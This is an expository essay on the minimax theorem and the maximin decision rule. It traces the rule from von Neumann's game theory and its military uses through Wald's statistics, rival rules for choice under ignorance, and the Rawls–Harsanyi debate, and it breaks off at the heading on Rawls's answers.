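# The minimax theorem and the maximin rule

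## The minimax theorem and its use by military planners

Under the maximin rule, a person compares the worst result each option could bring and chooses the option whose worst result is best. The minimax theorem, which the Hungarian mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928, is a result in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcome also depends on what other people choose. It shows that in a contest between two sides with exactly opposed interests, the most that one side can guarantee itself on average equals the least to which the other side can hold it. A cautious player therefore gives up nothing against a competent opponent. Later writers, starting with the statistician Abraham Wald, applied the rule to choices where there is no opponent, and most of the controversy about the rule comes from that step. Nobody disputes the theorem itself, but people disagree about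 how much of any real conflict it covers, as American military planners did in the 1950s and 1960s.

### A battle with a saddle point

In early 1943 a Japanese convoy had to carry troops from Rabaul, on the island of New Britain, to Lae in New Guinea. It could sail along the island's north coast or its south coast. General George Kenney, who commanded the Allied air forces, had enough aircraft to concentrate on only one route. Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, treated the decision as a game, and Bainbridge (2016), in *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea*, explains where its numbers come from. The voyage took three days by either route. On the northern route, a storm would hide the fleet for the first day, while the southern route had clear weather. If Kenney's aircraft were waiting on the wrong side of the island, he would lose one more day moving them.

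The table below shows each outcome in days of bombing. Game theorists call this a payoff matrix. It has a row for each of one player's actions and a column for each of the other's, and each cell shows what the row player gets.

| | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south | Worst case for Kenney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search north | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Search south | 1 | 3 | 1 |

One number per cell is enough because this is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one of the two players gains, the other loses. Every day of bombing helped Kenney exactly as much as it hurt the Japanese commander.

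The last column gives the security level of each option, which is the worst result it can produce. Searching north has a security level of 2 and searching south 1, so north is the maximin choice. The Japanese commander can reason the same way about losses, and the rule is then called minimax. Sailing north exposes the fleet to at most 2 days of bombing and sailing south to at most 3, so the fleet should also go north.

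The two guarantees meet at 2. The cell where they meet is a saddle point. It is the lowest number in its row (here tied) and the highest in its column, so neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Without a saddle point, the reasoning would never end. The storm makes north attractive to the fleet, so the aircraft will be there, so the fleet should go south, so the aircraft should go south, and so on. Here the reasoning stops at the saddle point, and Kenney gets his 2 days from searching north even if the Japanese commander has guessed the plan.

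In the event both sides went north. Allied aircraft sank all of the troop transports and half of the escorts.

### A game without a saddle point

Many games have no such cell. Here is a small one, again with the row player's gains in the cells:

| | Column one | Column two | Worst case for the row player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row one | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Row two | −2 | 1 | −2 |

A row player who must choose a single row can guarantee only −1, by playing row one. A column player who must choose a single column can hold the row player to 1, by playing column two. Because there is a gap between these two values, the endless reasoning starts again. Column two is the best reply to row one, row two is the best reply to column two, column one is the best reply to row two, and row one is the best reply to column one.

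Von Neumann closed the gap with mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a plan that picks among the actions at random, with probabilities the player has chosen. Suppose the row player picks row one with probability *p* and row two otherwise. The average payoff is then

- 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2 if the opponent plays column one,
- −*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 2*p* if the opponent plays column two.

The first rises with *p* and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at *p* = 3/7. Both are then 1/7, so randomising raises the row player's guarantee from −1 to 1/7.

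The column player can make the same calculation. Playing column one with probability *q* gives the row player an average of 4*q* − 1 from row one and 1 − 3*q* from row two. These are equal at *q* = 2/7, where both are 1/7. So the row player can guarantee an average of at least 1/7, and the column player can prevent the row player from averaging more. This amount is called the value of the game.

It is an average, though. Any single play still ends in one of the four cells, and the row player may well lose 2.

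### The theorem and why it holds

The theorem extends this result to every zero-sum game in which both players have finitely many actions. Write E(*p*, *q*) for the average payoff when the row player uses the mix *p* and the column player uses the mix *q*. Then

max over *p* of [min over *q* of E(*p*, *q*)] = min over *q* of [max over *p* of E(*p*, *q*)].

The left side is the highest payoff the row player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest payoff the column player can hold the row player to.

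Half of this is easy to prove, namely that the left side is never greater than the right. If the row player uses the mix with the best guarantee and the column player uses the mix that puts the lowest cap on the row player's average payoff, the resulting average must be at least the guarantee and at most the cap. The inequality holds even without randomising. In the game above, the left side is then −1 and the right side is 1.

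The harder part of the theorem to prove is that no gap remains between the maximin and minimax values. The shortest modern argument uses linear programming, the technique of maximising a quantity under constraints that are all straight-line inequalities. In the example, the row player wants the largest number *v* for which 5*p* − 2 ≥ *v* and 1 − 2*p* ≥ *v*. Adding 2/7 of the first constraint to 5/7 of the second cancels the terms in *p* and leaves 1/7 ≥ *v*, whatever the value of *p*.

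The weights 2/7 and 5/7 match the column player's mix because both solve the same problem. Any weighted average of the constraints gives an upper bound on *v*, and finding the lowest such bound is the "dual" of the original problem. This dual is also the column player's problem of limiting the row player's average payoff. By the duality theorem of linear programming, a problem of this kind and its dual have the same answer whenever that answer is finite. The answer is always finite in a finite game, because no average can be higher than the largest payoff in the matrix or lower than the smallest. The highest average payoff that the row player can guarantee is therefore also the lowest to which the column player can limit the row player.

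Von Neumann did not have this argument in 1928, since linear programming dates from 1947. Kjeldsen's *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (2001) traces how the proof became simpler. The French mathematician Émile Borel had introduced mixed strategies for symmetric games in 1921 and shown that a player with three options can always find a mix that breaks even against any opposing strategy. He expected this to fail with more options. By 1923 he had shown that it also held for five, but he still expected it to fail for large games. By 1926 he considered the question open.

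Von Neumann presented his own work in Göttingen in December of that year. His published proof was long and hard, and it showed that every function in a whole class of continuous functions, including average payoffs, has a saddle point. In 1938 Jean Ville gave a much easier proof that used only algebra. The economist Oskar Morgenstern came across it by chance in a library while he and von Neumann were writing *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and their 1944 book has a similar proof. They first showed that, for any payoff matrix, either the row player has a mix that averages at least 0 against every column, or the column player has a mix that holds every row to an average of 0 or less. Zero therefore never lies strictly between the two guarantees. Subtracting any number *w* from every cell gives the same result for *w*. Since no number lies strictly between the two guarantees, they are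 equal.

This simplicity later led to a quarrel. In 1953 the mathematician Maurice Fréchet argued that von Neumann had "simply entered an open door", because the result follows from theorems about linear inequalities that already existed in 1928. Von Neumann answered that nobody had seen the connection at the time. Kjeldsen supports him from her reading of the papers, since von Neumann never mentions systems of linear inequalities in the 1928 proof and still found the link odd as late as 1937.

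### What the guarantee covers

The theorem guarantees a player a minimum average payoff, even if the opponent knows the player's strategy. The row player in the second game can announce "row one with probability 3/7" and still average 1/7. In *Games and Simulations*, a RAND Corporation paper, Dalkey (1964) recalled how attractive it was to military analysts that a commander could lose nothing by telling the enemy about a minimax strategy. RAND is a research organisation that did much of its early work for the US Air Force.

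Dalkey added that if the enemy then played badly, one could only gain by the mistake. This slightly overstates the benefit. The cautious mix protects its user from a clever opponent, but in this game it yields 1/7 whatever the column player does, so its user gains nothing extra from a mistake. If the column player foolishly plays column one every time, for example, the mix still yields 1/7, while row one would yield 3.

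The guaranteed minimum also depends on several premises, and it can fail if one of them is false. There must be two players. Von Neumann began his 1928 paper with games for any number of players, but he could prove the existence of optimal strategies only for two. The players must want exactly opposite things, and both must know the payoffs, on a scale where averages are meaningful. The opponent must also be unable to foresee the outcome of the random draw, though knowing its probabilities does not help them. If the column player in the second game learns which row has been drawn, the row player gets −1 from row one and −2 from row two. The 3/7 mix then averages −11/7, which is worse than the −1 from openly playing row one every time.

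### Planning against what the enemy can do

RAND took up game theory early. Weintraub (2016), in *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality*, a review of recent histories of the field, describes RAND mathematicians working on duels between aircraft, fighters pursuing bombers, and submarines hunting submarines. The minimax theorem suits these problems because each has two sides, and a hit for one is a loss for the other.

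Haywood, an American colonel who had begun his study as a student at the Air War College, pointed out that US doctrine at the time was very close to the maximin rule. The doctrine required a commander to choose the course of action with the greatest promise of success in view of the enemy's capabilities, rather than the enemy's probable intentions. Under the maximin rule, the commander lists what the enemy could do, finds the worst case for each of his own plans, and takes the plan with the best worst case. Haywood called the doctrine conservative and thought game theory could help a commander see what he risked by departing from it.

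The Bismarck Sea table shows that risk. If Kenney had searched south because he believed the convoy would go that way, he would have had 3 days of bombing instead of 2 if he was right, but only 1 if he was wrong. Searching south is better on average only if the chance of a southern route is above one half. Haywood was more hesitant about mixed strategies, which he thought might be useful mainly for the commanders of small units.

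Facts disclosed long after Haywood's article raise the question of how well the battle illustrates the doctrine. Ravid (1990), in *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, wrote that these facts put the battle in a new light and bear on the core of Haywood's argument. Accounts of Allied intelligence differ on how well the convoy's route could be predicted. According to the Royal Australian Air Force, codebreakers supplied details of the convoy, and planners correctly worked out its likely route. The Naval Historical Society of Australia reports that Kenney had ordered an analysis of known Japanese sea routes, and that the route to Lae turned out to be a regular one. Bainbridge, however, holds that the intercepts gave the convoy's origin, destination and date but not its route.

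If Kenney did have a good idea of the route, he was acting at least partly on what he expected the enemy to do. The table cannot settle how he decided, because searching north is both the maximin choice and the best reply to a convoy expected in the north. A commander following the doctrine would have given the same order as one following his intelligence officers, so the outcome is weak evidence for either way of deciding.

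Half a century after Haywood, US Army officers were still trying to apply the idea. Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, defended basing plans on the enemy's capabilities, arguing that whatever the enemy intends to do is among the things it can do. But he conceded that a commander seldom has enough forces to cover every enemy option and still concentrate for an attack. He also questioned whether the two sides' interests are always directly opposed. After the Gulf War of 1991, the allies believed they had met all their objectives, while Saddam Hussein's government counted its survival as a victory. Cantwell thought the zero-sum assumption safer for a single engagement, where one side's loss does directly benefit the other.

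Cantwell's worked example, the Tannenberg campaign of 1914, has a weakness he did not discuss. He set four German plans against six Russian ones and ranked the 24 combinations from 1 (worst for Germany) to 24 (best). A computer then found the optimal mix: defend along the Vistula river with probability 0.923 and attack in the north with probability 0.077. This mix has a value of 9.462, while the best single plan guarantees 9. The arithmetic is right, but ranks only put outcomes in order. The step from 9 to 10 might be trivial and the step from 10 to 11 might mean the loss of an army, so an average of ranks has no clear meaning. A different scale with the same order could change the recommended probabilities. Choosing a single plan by its worst case avoids this problem because it requires only the order of the outcomes.

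### Why the enthusiasm faded

By 1964 Dalkey was describing RAND's early enthusiasm for military game theory in the past tense, and he gave two main reasons for its decline.

One objection was that the computation was too difficult. Games with any interesting military content proved extremely hard to solve, and games in which both sides attack and defend looked hopeless even for the best computers of the day. A strategy is a complete plan covering every situation that might come up, so a side that faces just twenty yes-or-no decisions has over a million strategies, and each needs its own row in the payoff matrix. Dalkey thought the pessimism premature. In test runs of a much simplified war game, a RAND program had gone through a matrix of 160 rows and 160 columns in two minutes, removing every strategy that some other strategy beat or matched whatever the opponent did, and it never ended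 up with more than six strategies per side. The objection has since lost force, because programs that train by playing against themselves now find strong strategies in games far too large to write out.

Dalkey's other reason, that nuclear war is not zero-sum, still applies. He illustrated it with a game in which Blue and Red can each aim mainly at the other's weapons or mainly at its cities and industry. In each cell below, Blue's result comes first.

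| | Red aims at weapons | Red aims at cities |
|---|---|---|
| Blue aims at weapons | even, even | catastrophe, win |
| Blue aims at cities | win, catastrophe | catastrophe, catastrophe |

Blue does at least as well by aiming at cities, whatever Red does, and the same is true for Red. So both aim at cities, and both are destroyed. A single number per cell cannot describe this game, because both sides lose in the bottom right corner. The maximin rule does not help Blue choose either, because both of Blue's rows have the same worst case.

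Dalkey's own remedy was to change the payoffs by assuming that each side worries increasingly about further damage as it nears a critical level. In his symmetrical example, each side then settles on using 0.375 of its forces against the other's weapons, and neither suffers critical damage. He admitted that this assumption probably greatly oversimplified national aims. Unlike a minimax strategy, which guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the other side does, each side's choice here is best only if the other side sticks to its own.

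### The reluctant duelist

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist who later worked at RAND, objected to minimax play even where all the premises hold. Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, describe him as almost obsessed with the trouble that game theory and economics had in dealing with uncertainty. In a 1956 article, he compared the minimax player to a reluctant duelist, who would rather not fight and wants only to get out with as little damage as possible. Ellsberg thought that people who play a game because they hope to win it have no reason to play like that.

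In the second game, suppose the row player has a definite estimate of how likely column one is. If the estimate is above 2/7, row one has a higher average than the cautious mix, and if it is below 2/7, row two does. At exactly 2/7, the mix and both rows have the same average. The mix never has a higher average than the better row, so a player who trusts any forecast of the opponent has no reason to prefer it.

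The reply to Ellsberg is that the row player can use the mix without forecasting what the opponent will do. Such forecasts are unusually unreliable because the opponent has every reason to make them wrong. An opponent who has played column one ten times in a row may keep playing it, or may be waiting for the row player to commit to row one before switching to column two. The mix averages 1/7 a round in either case. That is 20/7 less than row one wins if the opponent stays with column one, but row one loses 1 a round if the opponent switches.

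## Maximin when the unknown is nature and not an opponent

The reply to Ellsberg works because an opponent wants to be hard to predict. It does not apply to a fact of nature, such as the share of faulty light bulbs in a batch, because no one is trying to outwit the inspector who estimates it. Abraham Wald nevertheless built a general theory of statistics on the minimax rule. His theory deals with choice under ignorance, where the chooser can list the possible states of the world but has no probabilities for them. Many writers call this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

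### Statistics as a game

In 1939 Wald described estimating a quantity and testing a hypothesis as two cases of making a decision from data. His scheme starts from states of nature, the ways the world might be, which the chooser cannot control. For the inspector, each possible share of faulty bulbs is a state. A decision function is a rule, fixed in advance, that assigns an action to every possible set of data. The loss measures how bad each action is in each state. A rule's risk in a given state is its average loss over the samples that state could produce.

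These definitions turn a statistical problem into a payoff matrix, with a row for each rule, a column for each state and a risk in each cell. Wald's next major paper on the subject, *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945), is named for the rule he was looking for. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) clearly draws on von Neumann, beginning with theorems about zero-sum games and using them to show that minimax rules exist under rather weak conditions.

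Wald justified the minimax rule without assuming that nature is hostile. In a passage of his 1950 book, quoted in Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986), he wrote that a minimax solution "seems, in general, to be a reasonable solution" when a probability distribution over the states does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. This doesn't explain why ignorance should lead to caution rather than, say, to treating all the states alike.

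A probability distribution over the states, which statisticians call a prior, corresponds to the opponent's mixed strategy. An inspector who knew the prior could pick the rule with the lowest average risk under it. That lowest average risk depends on the prior, and the least favourable prior is the one that makes it highest. Where the minimax theorem carries over, the minimax rule has the lowest average risk under the least favourable prior, so a statistician who uses the rule acts as if they believed that prior.

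*Uniformly Best Constant Risk and Minimax Point Estimates* (Peterson, 1952) gives a test for minimax rules. Suppose a rule has the same risk *c* in every state and is the best reply to some prior. Any other rule then has an average risk of at least *c* under that prior. Its worst risk is at least as large as its average, so no rule has a worst risk below *c*, and the constant-risk rule is minimax.

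### Estimating a proportion from 100 trials

Suppose the inspector tests 100 bulbs from a very large batch, finds X faulty, and wants to estimate the true share *p*. The loss is the square of the error. The ordinary estimate is X/100. The minimax estimate is (X + 5)/110, as if the inspector had already tested ten other bulbs and found five faulty.

With this loss, the risk of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. For the minimax estimate,

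- the variance is 100*p*(1 − *p*)/110²,
- the bias is (5 − 10*p*)/110, and its square is (25 − 100*p*(1 − *p*))/110².

The terms in *p* cancel in the sum, which leaves 25/110² = 1/484, or about 0.0021, whatever the true share is. The estimate is also the best reply to a bell-shaped prior centred on one half (the beta distribution with both parameters equal to 5), so it passes Peterson's test.

The ordinary estimate has no bias, and its risk is *p*(1 − *p*)/100.

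| True share faulty | Risk of X/100 | Risk of (X + 5)/110 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00250 | 0.00207 |
| 0.3 | 0.00210 | 0.00207 |
| 0.1 | 0.00090 | 0.00207 |
| 0.02 | 0.00020 | 0.00207 |

The cautious estimate has a lower risk than the ordinary estimate only if *p* is between about 0.29 and 0.71, and even at 0.5 the risk is just 17% lower. At 0.1 its risk is more than double that of the ordinary estimate, and at 0.02 it is about ten times as high. An inspector who used the cautious estimate after finding 2 faulty bulbs in 100 would report a fault rate of 6.4%.

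The minimax estimate would be a sensible choice for a poll in a close two-candidate election and a bad one for light bulbs. But a statistician who can tell these two cases apart already knows something about the probabilities.

The least favourable prior is also an odd thing to believe, because it changes with the sample size, and nobody's opinion about a batch of bulbs should depend on how many the inspector plans to test. With 10,000 bulbs the minimax estimate is (X + 50)/10,100, which corresponds to a prior concentrated much more tightly around one half. The range of true proportions for which the minimax estimate beats the ordinary one shrinks to about 0.43 to 0.57. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Minimax statistical procedure* illustrates that the minimax rule isn't always the sensible choice with a sketch of two risk curves, where the rule with the slightly higher peak is the better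 one to use.

### Savage's objection and the rival rules

States of nature are not chosen to hurt the decision maker, as a competent opponent's moves are. Wald's guarantee still holds, but caution now means giving up possible gains, and the light bulb example shows how large those gains can be.

In *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), a review of Wald's 1950 book, the statistician Leonard Savage criticised Wald's pessimism and suggested looking at regret instead. The regret of an act in a given state is the best payoff available in that state minus the act's own payoff. The minimax regret rule is to choose the act whose largest regret is smallest. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) recommend it to elected officials, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards.

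Savage's change makes no difference in the light bulb example, though. In every state the best estimate is the true share, which has a loss of zero, so regret equals loss and the minimax regret estimate is again (X + 5)/110.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed another rule in the same year. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), it appeared in one of a series of short notes. The chooser picks the act with the highest weighted average of its best and worst payoffs, where the weight on the best payoff measures the chooser's optimism. An older rule, usually credited to Laplace, is to give every state the same probability and choose the act with the highest average payoff.

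The mathematician John Milnor compared these rules in a 1951 RAND memorandum, *Games Against Nature*. In his example with four acts, the rules lead to four different recommendations.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Average | Worst | Best | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
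| D | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

A is best if the states are equally probable, and B is best under maximin. C is best under Hurwicz's rule if the best payoff gets more than a quarter of the weight, because C then scores more than 1. D is best under minimax regret because its payoff is never more than 1 short of the best available.

### Why no rule satisfies Milnor

Milnor asked which conditions a good rule should meet. Some are hard to dispute: the rule should rank all acts consistently, not depend on how acts and states are labeled, and place an act above any other that is worse in every state. Three other conditions also look harmless.

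- Adding the same amount to every act's payoff in one state should not change the ranking.
- Adding a new act should not change the ranking of the old ones.
- Splitting a state in two, with the same payoffs in both halves, should not change the ranking.

Maximin breaks the condition that adding the same amount to every act's payoff in a state should not change the choice. Suppose we add 2 to every act's payoff in states 3 and 4 of the table. A's worst payoff is now 2 and B's is still 1, so maximin switches from B to A.

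Minimax regret breaks the condition about new acts. Adding an act E that pays 5 in state 1 and nothing otherwise raises the best available payoff in state 1. This increases D's largest regret from 1 to 4 and A's only from 2 to 3. The recommendation therefore changes from D to A, even though E has a largest regret of 4 and would not be chosen itself.

Assigning equal probabilities to the states violates the condition about splitting. If someone divides state 2 into "state 2 before noon" and "state 2 after noon", C has the highest total and replaces A as the choice.

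Milnor proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions, and a small case shows why. Since other acts must not matter, we can compare two acts at a time, such as (3, 0) and (1, 2) in a problem with two states. Subtracting 1 from both payoffs in the first state leaves (2, 0) and (0, 2). These differ only in the labels of the states, so the two acts must rank equally. The same argument works for any amount moved from one state to another, so only an act's total payoff can count. This is the equal-probability rule, which ranks (3, 0) above (0, 2). But splitting the second state in two turns these acts into (3, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2), which reverses the ranking.

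Anyone who chooses under ignorance therefore has to give up something that looked reasonable. Savage came to think the mistake was to do without probabilities. In the 1972 edition of his *Foundations of Statistics*, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics and argued that careful study leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities.

### Ellsberg's urn and a set of probabilities

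The condition about adding an amount is close to the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's own axioms. Ellsberg found a case in which many people reject that principle. *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. The table shows what four bets pay in dollars.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected payoff |
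|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 | 67 |

Most people prefer betting on red to betting on black. Most also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with $100 added for yellow. No probabilities fit both choices, because the first implies red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite.

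Ellsberg ran no controlled experiment, but he informally questioned people who knew the theory well. Some, including the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to Savage's axioms. Dalkey, the RAND analyst, cheerfully violated them. Savage himself violated them when Ellsberg last tested him, and stood by his choices after thinking them over.

None of the rules in Milnor's table explains the pattern either. All four bets have a worst payoff of 0 and a best payoff of 100, so maximin and Hurwicz's rule treat them as equal. The largest regrets are also equal within each pair. Ellsberg's explanation was that people in this position are only partly ignorant of the probabilities. They know that the chance of red is exactly one third, but only that the chance of black is between zero and two thirds.

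Gilboa and Schmeidler turned this into a precise rule, maxmin expected utility, which they published in 1989. An option's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The chooser considers a set of probability distributions, finds each option's lowest expected utility over the set, and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. The last column of the table gives the results for the urn, assuming that dollars measure utility. A bet on black could be worthless, because there may be no black balls, while a bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability two thirds whatever the mixture. The rule therefore yields both of the common preferences.

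This rule also includes the older rules as extreme cases. It is ordinary expected utility when the set holds a single distribution, and Wald's maximin when the set holds every possible distribution, because an option's lowest expected utility is then the utility of its worst outcome. Between these extremes, the set shrinks as evidence comes in. A chooser who learned that at least 20 of the 60 balls were black and at least 20 were yellow would value the bet on black at $22 instead of nothing.

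Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on preferences, the most important of which are certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. Certainty-independence weakens the usual independence axiom. Mixing two options with the same sure thing must not reverse the preference between them, but mixing them with the same uncertain option may. Uncertainty aversion means that if two options are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. In the urn, betting on black and betting on yellow are each worth nothing in the worst case. But whatever the urn contains, letting a fair coin choose between them gives a one-third chance of winning, which is worth $33. The coin raises the guaranteed expected payoff, as a mixed strategy does for the row player in a game without a saddle point.

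Their theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet these and a few standard conditions acts as if using the rule with some set of distributions. It doesn't determine which set. The urn's description provides one, but an investor or a health ministry has to decide how wide the set should be, and that decision determines whether the rule is mildly or extremely cautious. Designers of some theoretical AI agents face the same decision when they replace a single model of the world with a set of models.

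### Manski's case for minimax regret

The economist Charles Manski accepts that a planner may lack credible probabilities, but thinks maximin uses too little of what the planner does know. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) considers two treatments whose average results lie within known ranges. Suppose a standard drug saves between 50% and 60% of patients, and a new one between 45% and 90%.

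Under maximin, everyone gets the standard drug, because its worst-case survival rate is 50% and the new drug's is 45%. The upper limits don't affect this choice, so it would be the same if the new drug might save 99%. They do affect the choice under minimax regret. Wrongly using the standard drug could lower survival by up to 40 percentage points (90 − 50), and wrongly using the new one by at most 15 (60 − 45), so by this rule the new drug is the better choice if everyone must have the same treatment.

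A planner who can divide the patients minimizes maximum regret by giving the new drug to 40/(40 + 15), or about 73%, of them. The average shortfall is then at most 11 points, whichever drug turns out to be better. Manski compares this split to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. Under maximin, everyone still gets the standard drug.

The contrast is sharper in a clinical problem from Dominitz and Manski (2026), *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*. A doctor must either watch a patient who may be ill or treat the patient aggressively, which removes the disease but has side effects. Suppose an untreated patient scores 1 if healthy and 0 if sick, and a treated patient always scores 0.8. Watching is then better if the chance of illness is below 20%, but the doctor knows only that it is between 1% and 25%. Watching could score as little as 0.75, so a doctor using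 maximin would treat. A doctor using minimax regret would watch, because watching can score at most 0.05 less than treatment, while treatment can score as much as 0.19 less than watching. In this problem, a doctor using maximin would treat whenever the highest possible chance of illness is above 20%, no matter how low the lowest is.

These are good reasons to prefer minimax regret when the two rules differ and the worst-case result is not a matter of life and death. A planner who cannot accept any result below 50% has a reason to use maximin that the regret calculation leaves out. Milnor's objection also still applies, since adding a third drug could change how the planner divides patients between the other two. Manski holds that when no option is best in every state, a rule can only make a choice "reasonable", so he does not claim that minimax regret is optimal.

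### The list of states

All these rules need a complete list of the possible states, and maximin is particularly sensitive to where the list ends. If the doctor's upper limit for the chance of illness were 19%, watching would be better in every state. Raising the limit to 21% would make maximin recommend treatment, while minimax regret would not change its recommendation until the limit reached 39%.

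Drawing up the list of possible states is therefore a large part of the decision, and the theory gives little help with it. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Dominitz and Manski explain that the list can be too short or too long. A list that is too short relies on information the chooser does not have, and makes some options look worse in every state when they are not. If the list is too long, it ignores things the chooser knows and keeps options that could have been ruled out. One example of the first error is a minimax regret study of climate policy, co-written by Manski, which assumed that one of six climate models was correct. Dominitz and Manski now say that this assumption is unjustified.

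Their 2026 paper proposes a partial remedy. Each state gets a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which measures how firmly it belongs on the list, and an extra state stands for everything the chooser has not thought of. This works for minimax regret, where the chooser multiplies each regret by the state's degree of membership, but weighting payoffs the same way fails for maximin. If all payoffs are positive, a state with a membership of 0 gives every option a weighted payoff of 0. That is the worst case for every option, so all the options tie. The ordinary maximin rule doesn't have this defect because it leaves such states out.

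The chooser sets limits on how much better one option could do than another in the extra state. A regulator who suspects that a new chemical might have harmful effects nobody has yet imagined could set limits that allow banning it to turn out much better than permitting it. The chooser then doesn't need a complete list of states, but the limits are still guesses about something nobody has described.

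## Rawls's use of maximin and the charge of extreme caution

The philosopher John Rawls brought the maximin rule into political philosophy with *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He proposed to find principles for a society's basic institutions by asking what people would agree to if none of them knew who they would be. In this imagined situation, which he called the original position, people choose behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology but not their own class, talents or tastes, so nobody can press for rules that favour people like themselves.

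Rawls thought the parties in the original position would first secure equal basic liberties. They would then adopt the difference principle for income and wealth, which allows inequalities only if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Under this principle, surgeons should earn more if paying them more improves the lives of the poorest.

Someone who applied maximin behind the veil would arrive at this principle. Each possible society is an option, each position in it is a state, and a society's security level is how well its worst-off members live.

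### A rule for special circumstances

Rawls agreed that maximin is usually a strange way to choose. He thought it made sense when a situation has three features:

- the chooser has no reliable probabilities,
- the chooser cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees,
- the other options have outcomes that one could hardly accept.

The case for the rule is strongest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) points out that Rawls called maximin a "rule of thumb" for "special circumstances" and denied that it applies generally.

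Rawls argued that the original position is such a circumstance. The people in it have no basis for estimating their chances of being rich or poor. His principles guarantee them a satisfactory life, so they have little reason to gamble for more. A society that aimed only at the greatest total or average welfare might leave some people in serfdom if others gained enough. The people choosing are also bound by their choice for life, and can't revise it after the veil lifts.

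### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

The economist John Harsanyi had been using a similar thought experiment since 1953, with a different result. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he attacked Rawls's decision rule with an everyday example. A New Yorker is offered a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst result of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash. Maximin therefore recommends the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is, and by the same reasoning it would forbid ever crossing a street.

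Expected utility gives a more sensible answer. Suppose the difference between the two jobs matters only a thousandth as much as the difference between the Chicago job and death. Flying is still the better choice if the chance of a crash is below one in a thousand, and the real chance is far lower.

The example lacks two of Rawls's three features, since the odds of a crash are well known and the traveller cares a great deal about the better job. Harsanyi knew that Rawls had restricted the rule, but he argued that maximin leads to reasonable choices only when maximizing expected utility would lead to nearly the same ones.

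He therefore kept the original position but replaced maximin. Suppose a society has *n* members, with utilities *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, and a person behind the veil assumes an equal chance, 1/*n*, of being any of them. The expected utility of joining that society is (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*, which is its average utility. A rational chooser would pick the society with the highest average, so the veil leads to a form of utilitarianism.

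Harsanyi's chooser maximizes average utility rather than average income, and so can be quite cautious about money. Suppose each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility. Society X pays everyone $30,000, while society Y pays half its members $10,000 and the other half $80,000. Y has the higher average income, but X has the higher average utility, because a person loses more utility by falling from $30,000 to $10,000 than they gain by rising to $80,000. Harsanyi and Rawls would both choose X. If Y's poorer half earned $29,000, Harsanyi would switch to Y, while a strict follower of maximin would still choose X because its poorest members earn $1,000 more.

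Rawls objected to the equal chances because someone who knows nothing about their position has no evidence for 1/*n* or any other probability. Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, describes the dispute as between two of the older rules for choice under ignorance, Laplace's equal probabilities and Wald's maximin. Milnor's theorem favors neither side, since each rule violates one of his conditions.

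One of Harsanyi's two replies was that 1/*n* can stand for the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight, rather than for a belief about chances. Rawls's objection about missing evidence does not apply to that reading.

Harsanyi's other reply was that nobody can avoid using probabilities. A person who must choose between winning $100 if a candidate wins an election and winning $100 if the candidate loses acts as if the result they bet on is at least as likely as the other. In the same way, Harsanyi argued, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were almost certain. This reply is less convincing, because a single choice always fits some probability, but a pair of choices, like the ones people usually make in Ellsberg's urn problem, may not.

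Harsanyi also attacked the difference principle directly, with the example of a doctor who has only enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi thought the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the other patient would gain far more. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, similarly objected that maximin seems to require medical procedures that keep people barely alive even if paying for them reduces everyone else to poverty. Rawls had answered that the fortunes of rich and poor rise together in real societies. Arrow replied that maximin and utilitarianism would then recommend the same policies.

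### Rawls's answers

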